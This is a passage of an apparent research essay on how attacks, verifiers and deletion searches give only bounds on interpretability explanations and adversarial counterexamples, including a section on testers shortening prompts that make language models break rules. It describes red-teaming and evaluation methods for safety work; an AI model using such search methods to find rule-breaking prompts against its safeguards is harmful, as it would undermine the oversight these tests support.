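Components that work against each other seem to be common when models run normally. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's internal state on about 100,000 words and word pieces. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly undo what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated and −1 exactly opposite. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

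This result makes it more plausible that many faithfulness tests are not monotone, but it concerns whole layers. Patrawala and colleagues did not test circuits for particular tasks.

### Deletion in practice

Removing an irreducible circuit may not delete a dangerous capability. Removing the Name Mover Heads left most of the IOI behaviour intact, and the pairs of low-overlap circuits in the previous section suggest that a developer who finds one working circuit still knows little about what else could produce the behaviour. It would be safer to remove the circuit, test the full model again, search for whatever still produces the behaviour, and repeat.

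Even if the behaviour then disappears from the tests, the capability may remain. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These methods retrain a model, so the result isn't direct evidence about deleting circuits, but it shows that poor test performance doesn't prove a capability is gone.

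Small groups of neurons may also be a poor guide to how much a developer would have to change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yavuz often needed to change fewer than five, but did so by copying in values that favoured a particular wrong answer, in small models that already failed almost half of the two-step questions. Steering an uncertain model towards another answer is probably much easier than making it lose a fact.

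### Whether smaller means better understood

One reason to want the smallest explanation is that it should be easier to understand. The IOI circuit suggests that the number of parts is only a rough guide to how easy an explanation is to understand. Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes and described what most of them do as a short procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit is far smaller, but it can't explain how the full model chooses which name to attend to.

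The longer account also led to a correct prediction. If the model detects which name is repeated, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence repeating the other name, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence that used the already repeated name again had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

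Experiments with people show more directly that a short explanation can be hard to understand. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a model's input as long as the prediction stayed the same. For a passage about Nikola Tesla, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with more confidence. The reading questions in that set shrank from an average of 11.5 words to 2.3. People's accuracy fell from about 80% on the original questions to just over 30% on the shortened ones.

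Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with images in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*. Their models confidently classified small photographs of everyday objects when 95% of each image was masked, although people could not see anything meaningful in the remaining pixels.

In both cases the short explanation could still be useful to an overseer. A model that answers a question from the word "did" is not reading the question as a person would, and the overseer might have missed this in a longer explanation containing "Tesla" and "money". But the short explanation would show only that something was wrong with the model, or with its response to such unnatural inputs, and not how the model normally reaches its answers.

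These experiments compared shortened inputs with complete ones, so they don't measure the harm of using an irreducible explanation instead of a minimum one. A direct test would give some overseers an irreducible explanation and others the minimum explanation of the same prediction, then compare how well the two groups predict the model's behaviour and whether they decide differently about releasing it.

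## Counterexamples: when a finding that is not the smallest overstates safety

A counterexample that is larger than necessary makes a model look safer than it is, whereas an explanation that is longer than necessary makes it look more complicated. If the smallest change known to break a model is large, an overseer will naturally think the model is hard to break, although a much smaller change might break it too. So the argument that an irreducible answer is close enough is reasonable for many explanations but weaker for counterexamples.

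### The distance to the nearest failure

The *smallest adversarial perturbation* of an input is the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. Two common measures of a change's size are the largest change to any single feature and the sum of the changes to all features. Under either measure, the size of the smallest perturbation is the model's safety margin at that input, since no smaller change alters the prediction.

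The size of any change an adversarial attack finds is an upper bound on the margin, because the smallest change that alters the prediction can't be larger. A verifier gives a lower bound when it proves that no change up to a certain size alters the prediction.

Suppose a model has one feature x, the reference input is x = 0, and the correct class leads the other class by

lead(x) = 1 − 2x − 14·max(0, −x − 0.1).

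The prediction changes when the lead reaches 0. A typical attack follows the slope, moving x in whichever direction lowers the lead. Starting at x = 0, it moves right and ends at x = 0.5. To the left, the lead rises to 1.2 at x = −0.1, then drops steeply to 0 at x = −0.2. The true margin is therefore 0.2, and the attack overstates it by a factor of 2.5.

A simple verifier might use only the fact that the lead never changes by more than 12 per unit of x. The lead starts at 1, so it can't reach 0 within a distance of 1/12, and the margin is at least 0.083.

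Suppose x comes from a sensor whose readings can be wrong by up to 0.3. An overseer who has only the attack's result of 0.5, which is a loose upper bound, would approve the sensor, and the model would sometimes fail. An overseer who has only the lower bound would reject it, but because that bound is also loose, would also reject a safe sensor with errors of up to 0.15.

A better verifier splits the problem into cases. When x is at least −0.1, the lead is 1 − 2x, and otherwise it is 2.4 + 12x. Both are straight lines, so it is easy to find that they reach 0 at x = 0.5 and x = −0.2, which gives the exact margin of 0.2. Each ReLU unit in a network has two such cases, so n units have up to 2^n combinations. Modern verifiers use branch and bound, which tries to rule out many combinations at once.

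### Why attacks stop too early

The attack's answer of 0.5 is a local optimum, meaning that no small adjustment gives a smaller change that still alters the prediction. A local optimum is the continuous counterpart of an irreducible answer, and both can be much too large because the better answer lies elsewhere.

*AttackBench* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging change within a given size. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, which is harder because it must both find a change that works and shrink it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that the distance each minimum-norm attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum, so someone who runs several attacks can keep the smallest result.

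Another common remedy is to restart the attack from random points. In the example, any start below −0.1 leads to the true minimum, so a few random starts between −0.5 and 0.5 would probably find it. With hundreds of features, a random start is much less likely to lead to the true minimum.

An attack that finds nothing gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several reasons why a model can appear robust when it isn't. For example, the attack may be too weak, or the model may mask the gradients (the slopes the attack follows).

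An attack can miss many failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 cases, some of which contain failures that the designers hid from standard attacks. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples only with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly follows the slope within the allowed region. It found none, while the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. Because the designers hid these failures deliberately, the results don't show how often attacks miss failures in ordinary networks.

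### The exact distance is hard to compute

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Verification is probably easier than finding a smallest sufficient set of features, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because a single failing input proves that the margin is small. Even so, no polynomial-time method can compute the exact margin unless P = NP.

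Weng and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest change that alters a network's output is computationally hard when size is measured as the sum of all changes to the inputs. Their proof starts from the *set cover* problem, which is like opening as few fire stations as possible while covering every district of a city. A network can represent this with one yes-or-no input for each possible station and one hidden neuron for each district. A district's neuron fires if at least one open station covers that district, and the output changes only if every district's neuron fires. If all the inputs start at 0, the smallest change that alters the output switches on the smallest set of stations that covers the city.

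Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a cover at most c ln n times the size of the smallest, for any constant c below 1, where n is the number of districts. Weng and colleagues extend the construction to inputs with any numerical value and get the same limit, with n as the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, but the theorem describes how the limit grows with n and doesn't set one for a network of that size.

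The limit applies equally to attacks and verifiers. If a verifier's lower bound were always within a factor of 3 of the true margin, multiplying the bound by 3 would give an upper bound with the same guarantee.

### Exact distances in a small network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how far an attack's results were from the true minimum. They trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify the image as a given wrong digit. They did this for all nine wrong digits, which gave 90 cases.

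In each case, a strong attack supplied a first upper bound on the smallest change that would work. The verifier Reluplex then checked whether a smaller change would work, and a binary search narrowed the range until the upper and lower bounds were within 0.001 of each other, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

When Carlini and colleagues measured each change by its largest effect on any pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible changes averaged 0.038, and the average improvement per case was about 12%. They conclude that such attacks are close to optimal. This supports the view that an irreducible answer is good enough, but only on average. In many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% below the attack's. The finished cases were also probably easier than the rest, since the attack's changes averaged 0.063 over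 all 90.

When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly on that image for other digits too, because the slope initially led away from the smallest change. A small first step towards that change was enough to put the attack on the right path, but random steps didn't help much. An overseer who averages over many images could therefore miss a few where the attack consistently overstates safety.

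### Whether a defence works

Developers often defend a network with adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data. If later attacks need larger changes, the network may be safer, or the attacks may have become worse at finding small changes that work. This ambiguity was a serious problem when Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper. They report that researchers had already broken seven of the defences accepted at a major 2018 conference.

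In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, adversarial training raised the true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, a factor of 4.2. The attack's results rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so the attack alone would have given nearly the right estimate of the improvement here. The proof was still valuable because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also showed that the defence reduced the true minimum in 7 of the 35 cases, by 13% on average.

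Such a comparison doesn't always need exact margins. A defence has increased the margin if the lower bound for the defended network is above the upper bound for the undefended one. Weng and colleagues' figures allow this comparison for a three-layer digit network with 1,024 neurons per layer. Attacks on the undefended network changed the most-changed pixel by an average of 0.148, which is an upper bound on its average margin. After adversarial training, the proven lower bound averaged 0.173, so the average margin increased. With another defence, defensive distillation, the lower bound averaged only 0.038. That is above the undefended network's lower bound of 0.022 but below its upper bound, so it doesn't show that the true margin increased.

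### How far apart the bounds are

In Weng and colleagues' results, the gap between the bounds also widened quickly as networks grew. The table gives distances averaged over 100 images, where distance is the largest change to any pixel. The lower bounds come from their Fast-Lin method.

| Network | Lower bound | Exact | Attack | Attack ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
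| Digits, 3 layers of 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | unknown | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | unknown | 0.1303 | 16 |
| Everyday objects, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | unknown | 0.0187 | 21 |

In the two smallest networks, the attack found distances 4% and 19% above the exact distance, while the verifier's lower bound was too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the verifier. This may not hold for the larger networks, where the true distance could be anywhere in a range that spans a factor of up to 21.

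Verifiers have become much faster since then. In 2018, checking one input to an aircraft network with 300 hidden neurons could take hours. At the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems about a set of 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance networks, within the limit of 116 seconds each.

The competition fixes the size of the change in advance and asks whether any change of that size breaks the network. Its results therefore show how often verifiers reach an answer, rather than how far apart the two bounds are. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. Its results on some of the image benchmarks were:

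| Task and type of network | Parameters | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, convolutional | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs, residual | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| 100 kinds of object, residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarized | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Everyday objects, vision transformer | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. The transformers were the smallest networks here and had the lowest success rate. Some cases for the largest network change only a single pixel, whereas the transformer benchmark excludes cases that a simple verifier could already settle.

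Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the organizers penalized it for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. A lower bound may be wrong if the verifier that produced it is unreliable. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that others can check.

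A larger experiment in the same report shows more clearly how much uncertainty remains. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make them robust and easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The share of images for which the verifier proved robustness is a lower bound on the share the network classifies robustly, and adding the images on which it ran out of time gives an upper bound.

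| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Proved robust | Undecided | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 2/255 | standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Everyday objects, 2/255 | wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| Everyday objects, 8/255 | standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| Everyday objects, 8/255 | wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| Small photographs, 1/255 | standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
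| Small photographs, 1/255 | wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

Most of these ranges are narrow enough to be useful. But in the first two rows, the wide network has a lower proven share and a higher possible share than the standard network, so these results don't show which is more robust. Ranking them by proven share alone would favor the standard network, perhaps only because it is easier to verify.

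The narrow ranges also depend on the training, which is a way of choosing models for which the answer can be found. This training reduces accuracy, and the networks trained for changes of 8/255 classify only about 57% of ordinary images correctly. For other networks, fast bounds can still be very loose. *E-Globe* (2026) compared several fast verifiers with an exact solver on ten digit images and found gaps of up to 9.69 times when each pixel could change by 0.1, but much smaller gaps for changes of 0.01.

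### Shrinking a failing input

Programmers face a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want to know which part is responsible. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, present *delta debugging*, which shrinks the input automatically:

1. Split the input into two halves and test each. If one still causes the crash, continue with that half.
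2. If neither does, split the input into smaller pieces. Test each piece alone, then test the input without each piece, and continue with anything smaller that still causes the crash.
3. Stop when the pieces are single elements and removing any one of them prevents the crash.

In the case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the method reduced these to 3. It also reduced an 896-line web page to the single line that caused the failure. This is useful to a programmer, who needs a short example but not necessarily the shortest.

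Delta debugging returns a locally minimal input, which can still contain a shorter trigger. Suppose a calculator crashes when it divides by zero but rejects any expression with unmatched brackets. Delta debugging can't shorten "(1/0)", because removing one bracket makes the expression invalid and removing any other character prevents the division by zero. Removing both brackets leaves "1/0", which still crashes the calculator.

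A shorter trigger can also lie outside the result. Suppose lines 1 to 4 of an eight-line file crash a program together, and line 5 crashes it by itself. Delta debugging tests the first half of the file, which causes a crash, so it discards the second half. It ends with lines 1 to 4, none of which can be removed without stopping the crash, and never tests line 5 alone. A programmer who fixes only the bug triggered by those four lines still has a program that line 5 can crash.

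### Searching the lengths in order

*Bounded model checking* finds the shortest counterexample by checking possible lengths in increasing order. It applies to systems that move from state to state, such as a communication protocol. For each length k, it builds a logical formula that can be true only if the system can break the rule being checked in k steps, and passes the formula to a solver. It starts with k = 0 and stops when the solver finds a violation.

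The tutorial for the model checker NuSMV includes a counter that goes up by one at each step. The tool finds no violation at lengths 0 to 4 and finds one at length 5. The failed searches rule out a shorter one, so the shortest violation has exactly five steps. If the tool had run out of time after finishing length 4, the programmer would still know that any violation needs at least five steps.

The search can't easily show that no violation exists at any length, because that requires knowing a length beyond which further searching is unnecessary. In *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, Clarke and colleagues explain that finding the smallest such length is at least as hard as checking the rule itself, so they look for overestimates based on the system's structure.

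A verifier can use the same approach for images by increasing the number of pixels that may change. *FocusBranch* (2026) proved for 99.8% of its candidate cases that no change to three pixels would alter the prediction. It proved the same for four pixels in 98.8% of cases and for five in 86.6%. In the cases proved for five pixels, every contrastive set has at least six pixels. Testing every choice of five pixels separately would take far too long, so such proofs must rule out many choices at once.

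### Failing prompts

Testers of language models often start with a long prompt that makes a model break a rule and delete words until every remaining word seems necessary. If 12 words remain, the shortest failing prompt has at most 12 words, but a different prompt of 11 words or fewer might still make the model break the rule.

Both weaknesses of delta debugging also apply to shortening prompts. Two phrases may be removable only together, and deletion can't find a shorter prompt made of different words. There is a third problem if the language model's replies are random. Suppose a shortened prompt still causes the failure one time in twenty. A tester who tries it once will usually see no failure and put the deleted word back, so the final prompt may not even be locally minimal.

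A lower bound is much harder to get. In principle, testers could copy bounded model checking and try every prompt of one token (a word or part of a word), then every prompt of two, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. At a thousand prompts per second, the two-token prompts would take about a month and the three-token prompts about 4,000 years. Testers would still learn almost nothing about prompts of ordinary length.

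The difference between the shortest failing prompt found and the shortest one that exists matters most when a developer compares two versions of a model. If the shortest one found has 12 words for the old version and 40 for the new one, the new version may be safer, or it may only be harder to search, just as a defence that masks gradients defeats attacks without removing the failures. Using the same search on both versions doesn't show which is true. A careful report would give 40 words as an upper bound on the length of the new version's shortest failing prompt and describe how hard the testers searched.

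Prompt length may not be the right measure of safety either, because a long prompt in ordinary language may come up in normal use far more often than a short string of unrelated words. For accidental failures, the number of edits that separate a failing prompt from a common harmless one could be more informative, but finding a failing prompt still gives only an upper bound on the smallest number of edits needed, not a lower bound.

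Verifiers can prove lower bounds for some small language classifiers. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses two networks with 128 hidden neurons each, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and the other for medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence that kept its meaning, and drew the smallest box that contained the rewordings' lists of numbers. The verifier had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

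The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each proof covers all the rewritings in its box, but a rewriting that the designers didn't generate could fall outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any real sentence, so it doesn't necessarily give an upper bound on how much rewriting is needed to fool the system. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers.
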